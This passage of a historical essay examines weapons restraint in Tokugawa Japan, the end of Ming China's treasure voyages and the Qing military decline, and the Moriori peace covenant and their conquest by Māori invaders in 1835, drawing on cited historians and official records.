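For the years around 1688–1704, published figures range from about 500 guns to fewer than 50. Yabuta's evidence supports the higher figure. A Sakai register compiled in 1694 lists orders from 1652 onwards, and they fall just below 500 a year at the end. The register mixes repairs with new guns, so the number of new guns was lower than 500, but how much lower is unknown. The figure of 50 may be missing a zero. Sakai then had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths, so each had at most five to seven orders a year. Yabuta remarks that these numbers suit the title of Perrin's book, *Giving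 Up the Gun*.

Sakai's gunsmiths survived the first half of the eighteenth century mainly on repairs. One small domain, Takatori, sent them 349 guns in four separate years. Yabuta suggests that weapons stored in castles since the civil wars were wearing out and that their owners were having them overhauled. In 1746 the authorities allowed the Sakai smiths to make guns for farmers and hunters. The Inoue workshop received about 30 orders for new guns in 1752 and more than 200 a year by the early 1840s, and from the later 1840s it also made much larger guns. Hayashi (2024) points out in *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化* that the city's older gunmaking houses were declining while the Inoue grew, so the Inoue figures alone exaggerate the recovery. The city-wide count of the 1860s nevertheless shows that the trade as a whole did recover.

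### Guns in villages and castles

The smiths' order books do not show how many guns people already had. A common estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 were in circulation during the Tokugawa period. This estimate is based on the size of the warrior population, but farmers also owned guns, so the true number may be much higher.

In some places villagers owned more guns than the warriors did. Enomoto cites records from 1687 that list more than 1,000 guns for villagers in the Matsumoto domain and only 200 for its warriors. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so their number grew during the years when Perrin thought the Japanese were giving them up. After the rebellion that began in 1637, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

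These surveys also support the other side a little, because officials counted the guns in order to control them. They confiscated 500 of the 1,040 guns they inspected in Matsumoto and about 8,000 in Kishū, the domain around Wakayama.

The biggest change was in how people used guns. David Howell, whom Enomoto names among Perrin's critics outside Japan, describes village guns as farm implements, used against boar and deer but seldom against people. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an unwritten understanding under which protesters fired guns as signals but not at their lord's men, and lords generally did not shoot at protesters. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because the villagers thought him selfish.

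The warriors did not despise guns either. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls of instruction. Shoguns were proud of their marksmanship, and from 1620 the New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo. The shogunate also required lords to keep guns ready for its wars, and the small domain of Mibu had to store 80.

Perrin cites striking testimony from John Rodgers, an American naval officer who visited Tanegashima, the island that gave the Japanese matchlock its name, in 1855 and thought its people scarcely knew how to use firearms. But one foreigner's brief visit to one island is poor evidence about a whole country, especially when Japanese officials had counted thousands of guns elsewhere.

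### Peace, policy and abandonment

Even if the Japanese kept their guns, they made few new ones and hardly improved them. *Putting the genie back in the barrel* quotes historians who disagree about why. Conrad Totman wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended," and Peter Lorge similarly thinks that peace made Japan's gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Alexander Astroth argues instead that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation to keep guns from the lords, and that it then needed few new guns itself.

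The timing doesn't quite fit either explanation. Sakai's output rose for decades and reached 3,883 guns in 1653. Production should have collapsed soon after the siege of Osaka ended the civil wars in 1615 if peace alone had ended demand, and even earlier if the order of 1607 had been the cause. The two sharpest drops came after the edicts of 1657 and around 1700, when Tsunayoshi's rules covered the whole country. The timing of these drops favours Astroth's explanation, though he puts the effective policy too early if he dates it from 1607. The secret works at Sendai also support him, because a lord who thought guns were obsolete would not have made them in secret.

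The revival fits Totman and Lorge better, because demand for guns rose when war seemed possible again. Orders began to climb in the later eighteenth century and kept climbing as the shogunate encouraged military training and Russia pushed south towards Japan. Yabuta thinks these two developments drove the demand.

Control of domestic rivals therefore seems to account for most of the fall in production, and disuse for most of the lack of interest in better weapons. Abandonment explains very little of either. Dutch traders gave the shogun flintlocks, which strike a spark and need no burning cord, but the Japanese treated them as curiosities. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* notes that the matchlock remained the country's main firearm for more than three centuries. As in Hoffman's model, a ruler nobody could challenge had little reason to pay for improvements.

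The system coordinated restraint among the lords. Each could accept a small arsenal because the others had small arsenals too, which was verified through registers, road checks and hostages. The system lasted because one house was strong enough to enforce it on all the others, so it is a doubtful model for rivals who have no common ruler. Japan's restraint towards the outside world was unilateral, since Europeans and Americans went on improving their guns. For two centuries, distance and a lack of interest kept them from using those guns against Japan.

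### Perry and the treaties

Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan on 8 July 1853 with the most powerful cannon the Japanese had ever seen, as Daniyal Mahmood Ahmad recounts in the newspaper Al Hakam. Perry demanded a treaty and promised to return. He came back early in 1854 with a larger squadron, and the shogunate signed the Treaty of Kanagawa, which opened two ports to American ships in need of supplies. Under further treaties in 1858, the United States, Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands could trade at more ports. Their citizens in Japan answered to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts, and Japan could no longer set its own tariffs. A convention of 1866 capped most import duties at about 5%.

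Japan had warning of all this. Russian ships had raided Japanese outposts in the north in 1806 and 1807, and a British warship had forced its way into Nagasaki in 1808. News of Britain's victory over China in the Opium War reached Japan within a few years of the war, and in 1852 the Dutch told the shogunate that an American expedition was coming. Several Japanese writers had called for Western weapons or better coastal defences, one as early as 1825.

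The shogunate responded slowly, partly because of its own system of control. Any serious rearmament had to include the lords, who had most of the country's soldiers, but the shogunate had worked for two centuries to keep them from arming. The shogunate was also short of money, and the gunsmiths it had tightly controlled could not supply modern weapons. It eventually urged the lords to make their own guns. A society that keeps a weapon scarce by policing its own members may find it hard to rearm even when it sees the danger coming.

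### From matchlocks to battleships

Japanese buyers first reacted to the foreigners by ordering more matchlocks. Sakai's matchlock trade reached its late peak around 1861–1863, some eight to ten years after Perry's first visit. Yabuta shows that orders fell rapidly from 1865 as imported rifles took over. The Nippon Foundation says the domains rushed to buy arms from foreigners once the ports were open.

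Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that were old enemies of the shogunate, learned fastest. In 1863 British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of Satsuma, and in 1864 a Western fleet destroyed Chōshū's shore batteries. Both domains concluded that they could not expel the foreigners with the weapons they had, and bought many Western rifles. In 1866 Chōshū drove back a shogunate army sent to punish it. In 1868 the two domains and their allies overthrew the shogunate and set up a new government in the name of the young Meiji emperor. Japan governed itself throughout, but the regime that had restricted guns fell within fifteen years of Perry's arrival.

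The Meiji government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. Enomoto explains that rules of 1872 banned civilians from owning military firearms without a licence but left hunting guns alone. In 1876 the government stopped most former warriors from wearing swords in public. Its conscripts defeated a large samurai rebellion in Satsuma the following year. By 1895 Japan had beaten China, and in 1904 it went to war with Russia over Korea and Manchuria. It took the Russian base at Port Arthur in January 1905 and destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in May.

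*Putting the genie back in the barrel*, following Perrin, relates that the Meiji army fitted thousands of old matchlocks with modern firing mechanisms and that some soldiers still carried them in the war against Russia. If so, these guns can't have mattered much. The army's standard rifle in that war was a Japanese design from the 1890s, and British shipyards had built all six battleships in the fleet when the war began.

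Japan thus made up for two centuries of slow progress in firearms in about fifty years. It caught up quickly because it did not have to repeat the research. It could buy a finished rifle, hire people to teach its use and then copy it. Its own gunsmiths contributed less than one might expect. The matchlock trade disappeared soon after 1868 as the forges turned to blades and tools, and Hayashi notes that nobody practises the craft today. Japan's more general abilities probably mattered more. It had experienced administrators, a working tax system, many skilled metalworkers and a good number of people who could read Dutch technical books. Around 1850, before Perry came, the domain of Saga was already casting iron cannon with the help of one such book.

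Japan also needed time, and the Western powers allowed it some. They mainly wanted trade and harbours, which the treaties gave them without a conquest. They were also occupied with the Crimean War, a rebellion in India, a second war in China and the American Civil War, all between 1853 and 1865. And they obstructed one another. When the crew of a Russian warship occupied part of the island of Tsushima in 1861, the shogunate could not remove them, but Britain sent warships and persuaded them to leave.

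Foreign help still mattered when Japan defeated Russia in 1905. Under an alliance signed in 1902, Britain had to enter the war if a second power joined Russia, and loans raised in London and New York paid for much of Japan's war. Russia had to supply its army along a single railway thousands of kilometres long while facing revolution at home. The victory shows that Japan could match a European power in its own region under favourable conditions. A country facing united hostile states that refused to sell it weapons could not count on catching up in the same way.

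### What Japan lost

Of the four kinds of displacement, Japan mainly suffered the loss of its freedom of policy. It kept its main islands and its own government. Under the treaties of 1858, however, foreign residents remained outside Japanese law until 1899, and Japan did not fully regain control of its tariffs until 1911. Until then, it could not protect new industries with high duties, as the United States and Germany did.

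Japan's economy had also fallen behind, because Britain and other countries had industrialised while Japan was closed. Restrictions on travel and trade probably contributed to this, but the shortage of modern guns did not. Japan might have lagged even without the restrictions, as most of the world did.

Japan did, however, have more than two centuries with almost no war, which few European states of the time could match. The harmful consequences came late. One was that Japan, as in Schmookler's parable, had to become like the powers it feared. In 1876 it used warships to impose an unequal treaty of its own on Korea, and in 1910 it annexed the country.

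## Ocean fleets and guns in Ming and Qing China

The Ming dynasty stopped sending great fleets into the Indian Ocean in the 1430s, and its court deliberately broke up the ocean-going fleet. China's maritime supremacy "vanished abruptly in the 1430s", according to an article in Education About Asia, only decades before the age of European exploration. The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, kept its guns but let them fall behind during a long peace. China lost wars to Britain, France and Japan between 1839 and 1895. Popular accounts often trace these defeats to the end of the Ming voyages, but the loss of the fleet had little to do with the Qing guns falling behind.

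### The treasure voyages

Zheng He, a eunuch who served the Yongle emperor, commanded seven expeditions between 1405 and 1433. Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages*, part of a university textbook, puts each expedition at 20,000 to 32,000 men and the first fleet at 317 ships, though other counts give 255. The fleets called at ports in South-East Asia, Sri Lanka and India, and later reached the Persian Gulf and East Africa. Zheng He gave lavish presents to foreign rulers and brought their envoys to China, but he also deposed rulers in Java, Sumatra and Sri Lanka. The China Project's *The last voyage of famed Chinese admiral Zheng He* therefore questions the popular belief that the voyages were peaceful.

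The textbook describes the voyages' goals as diplomatic rather than commercial. The historian Yiu Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, argues that the voyages also gave the Yongle emperor money for his other projects. Yongle was building a new capital at Beijing, rebuilding the Grand Canal to supply it, and fighting the Mongols. The palace and the government shared treasuries, with officials keeping the accounts and eunuchs holding the keys. Yongle let his eunuch commanders draw money and goods directly from these treasuries, and eunuchs also took charge of whatever the fleets brought home. The officials therefore had to fund the voyages but could not use the proceeds without the emperor's permission.

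Historians usually explain the end of the voyages by their enormous cost. Siu argues that they brought in revenue and took up a fairly small part of the budget, but that officials feared the emperor would pay for more and more projects in the same way. Eunuchs held the goods, which could explain why officials complained of modest returns. No complete accounts of the voyages survive to show whether the empire as a whole made a profit.

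The officials got their chance in 1421, when lightning set fire to three new palace halls in Beijing. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked for criticism, and his officials attacked the voyages. He suspended the voyages and imprisoned some of his critics. He ordered another voyage early in 1424, but died that summer. His son, who owed his throne largely to the officials, cancelled the voyages at once. Yongle's grandson revived them in 1430, right after the minister Xia Yuanji died. Xia had managed the empire's finances for three decades and strongly opposed the voyages. When the grandson died in 1435, an eight-year-old boy inherited the throne and the officials governed in his name.

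To make the decision permanent, they abolished the post of commandant of sea-going vessels, dismissed his troops, and had the ships demolished or converted into boats that could not sail the deep sea. They transferred the marines to river transport and stopped most official production of silk, porcelain and ironware. They also took the treasuries away from the eunuchs, and in 1436 the court gave the emperor a separate fund, worth 15% of the tax grain, to keep him from using the rest. The young emperor began to encourage overseas missions again as he grew up, but the Mongols captured him in 1449. Macmillan adds that after 1474 the Chinese broke up all remaining ships with three or more masts for lumber.

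The court chose to abandon its long-distance fleet. It had the ships and the crews, but it stopped using them and made it hard for a later emperor to start again. It gave up only its own fleet, though, and private shipping soon grew. In 1437 the court let people in one coastal region fish at sea again, and fishing became a cover for overseas trade. Siu found that most of the smuggling cases in the court records up to 1529 involved local officials or military officers. In 1449 one of the new seafarers, a pirate leader named Huang Xiaoyang with more than 300 sea-going ships, began a siege of Guangzhou that lasted for months. The court responded by renewing its bans on sailing, but trade continued, and in 1567 the court formally allowed private merchants to go abroad.

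### Four centuries between the fleets and the Opium War

The last treasure voyage ended 406 years before the First Opium War began. As an illustration, if Britain was three times as powerful as China by then, and the gap had widened steadily since 1433, it would have widened by less than 0.3% a year. Many generations of Chinese rulers could have reversed the decision to end the voyages in that time.

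The gap did not widen steadily, either. The Ming coastal fleet defeated Portuguese ships near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522. In 1662 Zheng Chenggong, a Ming loyalist whose family had grown rich from the private sea trade, forced the Dutch to surrender their main fort on Taiwan. Chinese forces could evidently still defeat European expeditions in their own waters more than two centuries after the treasure voyages.

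Meanwhile, the greatest dangers to the Ming came by land. In 1449 the Mongols captured the emperor and went on to reach the outskirts of Beijing. In 1644 Chinese rebels took the city. The Manchus, a people from the north-east, then invaded and founded the Qing dynasty. An ocean fleet would have been little help against any of them, and its money and men might have been more useful on the northern frontier.

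The end of the voyages hurt Malacca more than China. Malacca's sultans sent tribute to the Ming, and Zheng He's fleets had used the port as a base. When the Portuguese under Albuquerque captured it in 1511, the sultan asked the Ming for help, but no Chinese fleet came. Albuquerque's small force would have had much more trouble holding Malacca against even one of Zheng He's expeditions. The decision of the 1430s may therefore have contributed to the displacement of Malacca, a small state that had lost its protector, rather than of China.

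If the Ming navy had survived until 1839, it might have kept China better informed about foreign ships and weapons. But it could also have stagnated, as Hoffman's model would predict, because Zheng He's fleets met no naval power close to their strength.

### When Chinese guns fell behind

In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that China fell behind Europe in gunpowder weapons twice. The first gap opened in the fifteenth century, when Europeans developed better artillery. Andrade thinks differences in city walls were a major reason. Chinese cities had very thick walls with cores of packed earth, which a big gun could hardly damage. Big guns were more effective against the thinner stone walls of medieval Europe, so Europeans had more reason to build them. China closed this gap quickly after fighting the Portuguese in the 1520s, partly by copying their guns.

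Andrade believes China and Europe were then roughly level until the middle of the eighteenth century. Chinese soldiers had a long tradition of drill, and in the seventeenth century Chinese and Korean forces beat small Dutch and Russian ones. He accepts that the Dutch had better ships and that both the Dutch and the Russians built better fortresses. The second and larger gap opened after about 1760, by which time the Qing had destroyed the Zunghars of Central Asia, their last dangerous neighbours. The Chinese army fell out of practice, while Europeans went on fighting one another and applied the new science of ballistics to their guns.

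The economic historian Peer Vries praised Andrade's book in his review, *The Age of Gunpowder* (2017), but doubted that China and Europe were ever militarily level in the seventeenth century. He wrote that the four infantry battles in Andrade's evidence were "just skirmishes", with no more than a couple of hundred Europeans in any of them. The Europeans were outnumbered in three of the battles, and Korean musketeers played the central part in defeating them in two. Vries also pointed out that military knowledge flowed only from the West to China from the seventeenth century onwards, which would be surprising if neither side was ahead.

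His objections are a good reason to doubt that a Qing army could have beaten a large European one, but they matter less to the question of displacement. A state on the other side of the world could conquer Chinese territory only with the soldiers it could ship or march there, which in the seventeenth century was a few hundred or at most a few thousand. The Qing could defeat forces of that size even if Qing guns were somewhat worse.

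Vries's criticism of Andrade's account of the long peace is more damaging. The victory over the Zunghars was no great test, because they numbered only about 600,000 and had few advanced weapons. The period that followed was not very peaceful either. Qing expeditions to Burma between 1765 and 1769 were disastrous, those to Vietnam in 1788–1789 went badly, and an invasion of Nepal in 1791–1792 achieved little militarily. In 1809–1810 the government had to ask the British and Portuguese to help it suppress pirates. None of this led to reform, so lack of practice can't be the whole explanation.

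Andrade can reply that he claims only that no war was threatening enough to trigger major innovation. The Qing could lose in Burma without any risk that a Burmese army would march on Beijing. Vries blames "negligence, arrogance, and unwillingness" as well as money. Qing military spending fell in the first half of the nineteenth century and was a fraction of Britain's, both per head and as a share of the economy.

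No emperor decided to do without modern guns. Qing arms declined through disuse, but the government was partly to blame. In 1793 the British envoy George Macartney brought the Qianlong emperor many presents, including modern weapons and a model of a British warship. The emperor had little interest in them, and British soldiers who looted his summer palace in 1860 reportedly found two of the guns still in storage. The Qing could have bought or copied such weapons decades before they needed them. If the gap with Britain opened around 1760 and Britain was three times as powerful by 1839, the gap grew by about 1.4% a year, so the government had plenty of time to act if it had been paying attention.

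### The First Opium War

British merchants paid for Chinese tea largely by selling Indian-grown opium, although Chinese law prohibited the trade. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium at Guangzhou. Britain demanded compensation and better terms of trade, and in June 1840 an expedition arrived with about 4,000 soldiers, 16 warships and four armed steamers. Reinforcements had brought the army to more than 10,000 by the summer of 1842.

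The Qing had about 800,000 soldiers on paper. Most of them served in small garrisons across the empire, where they also acted as police, and reinforcements took weeks or months to march to the coast. The British could sail wherever they chose and attack before help came, so they often outnumbered the Qing soldiers they fought. At Zhenjiang, in the last major battle, about 7,000 British and Indian soldiers attacked a city that only about 1,600 Qing soldiers defended from inside.

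Chinese soldiers fought with matchlocks, bows and spears. Their coastal forts had many cannon, but the crews could barely turn them to follow a moving ship. British troops landed outside the guns' line of fire and took the forts from behind. On 7 January 1841, at the mouth of the river below Guangzhou, the British killed more than 250 Chinese soldiers and lost none of their own.

The steamer *Nemesis* was the most advanced ship in the war. John Laird's shipyard in Birkenhead had built her of iron for the East India Company, the trading company that governed much of India. She was about 184 feet long but drew only five or six feet of water, and she could steam against wind and current, so she could enter shallow creeks where sailing warships could not go. She carried two heavy guns on pivots. In the battle of 7 January, one of her rockets blew up a Chinese war junk, killing everyone aboard.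 Steamers also towed the big sailing warships up rivers. The Qing had no comparable vessel, but neither did most of the world, since iron warships had barely existed a few years earlier.

Technology let the British win battles with few losses, but they also had to find a target that mattered to the court. They captured several ports in 1840 and 1841 without getting a settlement that both governments would accept. In 1842 they went up the Yangzi and took Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal. This cut off Beijing's main grain supply. They then prepared to attack Nanjing, and the court gave in.

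The canal links the war only weakly to the end of the treasure voyages. Siu mentions that the officials of the 1430s stopped sending tax grain to Beijing by sea and relied increasingly on the canal. The Qing inherited this arrangement, which meant an enemy could cut the capital's supplies by blocking the canal. But when the canal silted up in the 1820s, the government hired private junks and shipped a large part of the grain by sea. In 1842 the British navy could have stopped such ships as well as the canal traffic.

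By the usual count, fewer than a hundred British soldiers and sailors died in battle during the war. Disease killed more than 400 of the British garrison on Zhoushan Island in the second half of 1840. Estimates of Chinese killed and wounded go up to about 20,000.

Under the Treaty of Nanjing, signed on 29 August 1842, China ceded Hong Kong Island to Britain and opened Guangzhou, Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai to British trade. It also had to pay 21 million silver dollars, set fixed customs duties, and abolish the monopoly of the merchants who had handled foreign trade at Guangzhou. A further treaty in 1843 placed British residents under British law.

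### Why Self-Strengthening failed against Japan

Serious reform began only in 1861, nearly two decades after the Treaty of Nanjing. The court treated the defeat as trouble on a distant coast, and from 1850 it was fighting for survival against the Taiping rebels in a civil war that killed perhaps 20 million people. Britain and France attacked again in 1856 and occupied Beijing in 1860.

Supporters of self-strengthening wanted to adopt Western weapons and the industries that made them while keeping Chinese political institutions. Provincial leaders such as Li Hongzhang, who had raised armies against the Taiping, did much of the work. They opened an arsenal in Shanghai in 1865 and a shipyard near Fuzhou in 1866, hired foreign engineers, and had technical books translated. Li later bought two German battleships, the *Dingyuan* and the *Zhenyuan*, which were larger than any ship Japan had when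 it went to war with China over Korea in 1894.

China lost that war on land and at sea. Japan drove its army out of Korea within two months of the declaration of war, and on 17 September 1894 Li's northern fleet lost five ships near the mouth of the Yalu River, while the Japanese fleet lost none. The two Chinese battleships survived many hits, so their armour was good enough. But the Japanese ships were generally faster and had dozens of new quick-firing guns, while the Chinese had very few. The northern fleet had acquired hardly any major ships since 1888, and officials had diverted naval money to rebuilding the Summer Palace for the Empress Dowager Cixi. Some of the fleet's shells reportedly contained sand or cement instead of explosive. The remaining ships surrendered in the harbour of Weihaiwei in February 1895.

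Vries agrees with Andrade that the reforms achieved a good deal in military hardware, but he calls the fundamental problem institutional. China had no unified military command, and the regional fleets belonged in practice to regional officials. When the French destroyed the southern fleet at Fuzhou in 1884, Li kept most of his northern ships out of danger. Ten years later, the southern fleets left Li's fleet to fight Japan almost alone. After the surrender at Weihaiwei, a Chinese officer asked the Japanese to return one ship because it belonged to the Guangdong squadron, which he said had no part in the war.

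The government was also poor. Vries stresses that it collected much less revenue, as a share of the economy, than Western states or Japan. It had managed with few officials and low taxes while it had no strong enemies. It also still supported hundreds of thousands of hereditary soldiers, the bannermen, who had become almost useless in battle. Reform remained piecemeal, and policies kept changing. Japan caught up faster partly because it had a single national army.

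The Manchu court had reasons to avoid such a change. It ruled a mainly Chinese population and relied on the bannermen and the old system of government to stay in power. A national army under a strong finance ministry might have defeated Japan, but its commanders might also have threatened the dynasty. China could buy a battleship in a few years, but raising the taxes and building the chain of command needed to keep a fleet modern would have required a different kind of state.

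### What China lost

The table lists the main losses from the wars and treaties between 1842 and 1895.

| Settlement | Land | Freedom of policy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1842–1843 | Hong Kong Island | five open ports, fixed duties, British law for British residents | 21 million dollars (about 15 million taels of silver) |
| Britain and France, 1858–1860 | Kowloon, to Britain | more open ports, foreign diplomats in Beijing, legal opium imports | 16 million taels |
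| Russia, 1858–1860 | about a million square kilometres in the north-east | open trade along the border | none |
| Japan, 1895 | Taiwan and the Penghu Islands | more open ports, foreign factories allowed in them | 230 million taels |

China's payment to Japan included 30 million taels for the return of the Liaodong peninsula, which Japan had also taken but gave up when Russia, Germany and France objected. The total payment was more than twice the Qing government's yearly revenue.

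China lost much of its freedom to set its own policy and a good deal of land, though most of that land was thinly populated and far from the centre. The economist Angus Maddison estimates that China's share of world output fell from about a third in 1820 to about 9% in 1913. The Taiping war and the industrialisation of other countries probably account for most of this fall.

China kept its self-government, except in the ceded territories and the foreign districts of some ports. It was too large for any one power to conquer easily, and the powers watched one another closely, as when several of them made Japan give back Liaodong. Britain also had reason to keep a government in Beijing that could enforce the treaties and pay what it owed, and in the 1860s it helped the Qing defeat the Taiping. When a revolution ended the dynasty in 1912, a Chinese republic replaced it. China regained control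 of its tariffs around 1930 and ended the legal privileges of British and American residents in 1943, a century after Britain first obtained them.

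## The Moriori, the Māori and the musket

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand, lost far more than Japan or China did. They had forbidden killing for centuries when about 900 Māori landed in 1835. The Māori took their land, killed several hundred of them and enslaved the rest. By contrast, mainland Māori tribes facing neighbours with muskets in the same period bought muskets of their own.

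### Nunuku's law

The Moriori are a Polynesian people closely related to the Māori. Their ancestors reached the islands between about 1000 and 1400. According to *Moriori*, a programme from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, historians still debate the route, and many Moriori believe the first arrivals came directly from eastern Polynesia. Contact with New Zealand ended about 600 years ago.

The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), an agreement between the Moriori and the Crown, retells the story of Moriori law that elders recited in the nineteenth century. Later migrants brought old feuds with them, and fighting and cannibalism broke out. Nunuku-whenua, a spiritual leader with relatives on both sides, ordered them to stop killing. Men could still fight with wooden staffs about as thick as two thumbs, but had to stop as soon as anyone drew blood. Nunuku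 cursed anyone who disobeyed.

The Moriori laid their weapons of war on a sacred altar. At a coming-of-age ceremony, a father took down a weapon, handed it to his son and explained that people had once killed with it. The boy put it back as a promise never to take a life. The Moriori thus gave up their weapons deliberately rather than letting them fall out of use, since each generation learned what the weapons were for and gave them up again. Oral tradition can't show exactly when the law began or how often people broke it. But according to the deed's historical account, which the Crown accepts, the Moriori largely honoured the law and ostracised those who did not.

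Isolation made the law workable. The islands had perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people, plenty of seals, fish and seabirds, and few differences of rank. They had no trees large enough for ocean-going canoes, so the Moriori built smaller craft from flax stalks and kelp, which could reach the outlying islets but not New Zealand. Everyone within reach had accepted the same law, so the restraint was coordinated, and it lasted without a shogun to enforce it. On islands this small, neighbours would also have quickly noticed a group preparing for war.

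When outsiders arrived, the same law bound only the Moriori. In 1791 a storm blew the British ship *Chatham* off course to the islands, where its crew shot dead a man named Tamakaroro in a misunderstanding over fishing nets. According to *The British*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, the elders thought the Moriori were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors. Sealers and whalers followed, bringing new diseases. By the 1830s they had almost wiped out the seals that gave the Moriori food and winter clothing. Some of the crews included Māori, who took news of the islands home.

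### The invasion of 1835

The invaders belonged to two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. After wars at home in Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, they had moved south to what is now Wellington. According to the New Zealand Government's deed, they had heard the islands were good for settlement and believed the Moriori would hardly resist, so the Moriori's peacefulness was part of the reason for the attack.

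The two tribes had muskets but no ship that could make the voyage, so they travelled on a British vessel, the *Rodney*. It made two trips, landing the first party on 17 November 1835 and the second, of about 430 people, on 5 December, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*. The ship was overcrowded and the passengers arrived weak. The Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health. The newcomers then began to walk across the islands to claim the land, as their custom required, and killed a few Moriori who resisted.

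Early in 1836 about 1,000 Moriori met at Te Awapātiki, an ancient meeting place on the east coast, and debated for three days. The younger men wanted to fight. They argued that the Moriori were strong and outnumbered the newcomers two to one, even if they had not fought for centuries. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, replied that the law was a covenant with the gods that nobody could break. The council agreed to offer peace and a share of the land. The invaders attacked as soon as the Moriori returned to their villages.

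Māori accounts from the 1870s put the number killed in 1835–36 at about 300, or a sixth of the Moriori. Records made by Moriori elders list 1,561 deaths from all causes between 1835 and 1863. The two sets of figures are consistent. If 101 people were still alive in 1862, the elders' list implies a population of about 1,660 in 1835, a sixth of which is 277.

| Year | Moriori on the islands |
|---|---|
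| 1835 | about 1,700 to 2,000 |
| 1848 | fewer than 300 |
| 1862 | 101 |
| 1870 | about 90 |
| 1901 | 31 who identified as Moriori in the census |

The first killings account for only about a fifth of the deaths. Most of the other victims died as slaves, from overwork, hunger, violence and European diseases, or from what the Moriori called *kongenge*, a deep despair. Epidemics killed Māori on the islands too, but Māori could still raise families. They forbade the Moriori to marry or have children, so the Moriori population could not recover.

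Britain might have protected the Moriori. James Busby, its representative in New Zealand, warned the authorities in New South Wales in 1836 that the expedition would probably end in the Moriori's "extermination or enslavement", but they did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but posted no official there until 1855, and the local magistrate proclaimed the slaves free only in 1863. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, found in its 2001 Rekohu report that this failure to stop the slavery had breached the Treaty of Waitangi (Verdon, New Zealand Herald).

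Most of the conquerors had gone back to Taranaki by 1868. When the Native Land Court met on the islands in 1870, nearly 100 Moriori and only about 20 Māori lived there. The court still awarded more than 97% of the main island to Māori, because it gave great weight to conquests made before 1840. The Tribunal later concluded that the Crown should have secured at least half the land for the Moriori. Without the court's ruling, the Moriori might have recovered much of the land simply because most of the invaders had left.

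### Whether resistance could have succeeded

The Moriori had given up lethal fighting rather than a technology. They had never owned guns. If Nunuku had never lived, they would probably still have met the invaders with clubs and spears, but they would also have had war leaders and men with experience of battle.

Warriors with clubs and spears could sometimes defeat opponents with muskets. In about 1807, at Moremonui in northern New Zealand, the Ngāti Whātua tribe had only traditional weapons but ambushed and beat a Ngāpuhi force armed with muskets, according to Te Ara's *The musket-wars period*. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* quotes the historian Paul D'Arcy, who found examples all over the Pacific of warriors who waited for a volley and then rushed the gunmen while they reloaded.

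The best time for the Moriori to attack was between the *Rodney*'s two landings. For eighteen days, only about 470 newcomers were on the islands, many of them sick and some presumably children. But the Moriori did not know what the newcomers intended. By the time of the council, the invaders had recovered and roughly doubled in number.

The two-to-one advantage is also less impressive than it sounds, because it seems to compare whole populations, not fighters. Te Ara says 1,000 men attended the council, but that would be more than half of all Moriori, so the meeting probably included women or the estimate is too high. Unlike the victors at Moremonui, who had grown up with war, no living Moriori had fought in one. A general rising in 1836 would probably have failed, though it might have inflicted enough losses to make the invaders accept a division of the land. The invaders would have needed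 another European ship to bring any reinforcements.

Resistance could hardly have turned out much worse than submission did, but the elders could not have known that, and by all accounts they did not base their decision on the odds. Te Ara notes that the Moriori were later proud that none of them had killed a Māori. In the deed, their descendants reject the description "conquered people" because their ancestors kept the covenant. The Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri Iwi Trust's *NMoWIT Submission Proposed Vesting of Taia Historic Reserve* (2021) contradicts this, saying that the iwi's ancestors "comprehensively conquered and subjugated" the islands and have held authority there ever since.

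### Survival and settlement

Many New Zealanders grew up believing that the Moriori had died out. When Tommy Solomon, a farmer on the main island, died in 1933, many people thought he was the last of them. But he left children, and other Moriori had married into Māori families. In 1916 and again in 1946, the government's *School Journal* taught children that the Moriori were an inferior, extinct race. Some descendants hid their ancestry as a result. The Waitangi Tribunal found that the Moriori were the same people as the Māori but had become a unique tribe through isolation.

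Nineteenth-century ethnologists assumed that weaker races would inevitably give way to stronger ones. This assumption helped to create the false story of Moriori extinction, which then seemed to support it. Politicians later cited the story to justify European colonisation.

A 1980 television documentary and a 1989 book by the historian Michael King helped revive Moriori identity. By 2020 the Moriori trust had about 2,000 registered members, most of whom lived away from the islands. In 2021 Parliament approved a settlement that included a Crown apology, 18 million dollars, culturally important land and half of Te Whanga Lagoon, according to RNZ's *Treaty of Waitangi settlement for Moriori completed as bill passes final reading*.

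The conquest is still the subject of legal disputes. The Moriori trust went to court to stop the Crown from transferring land rights on the islands to Ngāti Mutunga. A High Court judge struck out that part of the claim because it would interfere with Parliament's power to legislate, but she left the Moriori free to ask a court to rule on the customary rights themselves. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Lanauze v Attorney General* (2026) dismissed the trust's appeals in June 2026. In September, a bill to settle Ngāti Mutunga's own claims against the Crown passed its first reading. The New Zealand Government's *Advancing Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri settlement* (2026) reports that the settlement includes 13 million dollars in financial redress and 5 million for cultural revival. The next day, a second bill, which would make the two peoples joint owners of the lagoon bed, also passed its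 first reading. Nearly two centuries after the invasion, the Moriori have regained some land and a share in local decisions, but not the exclusive authority they claim.

### The Musket Wars

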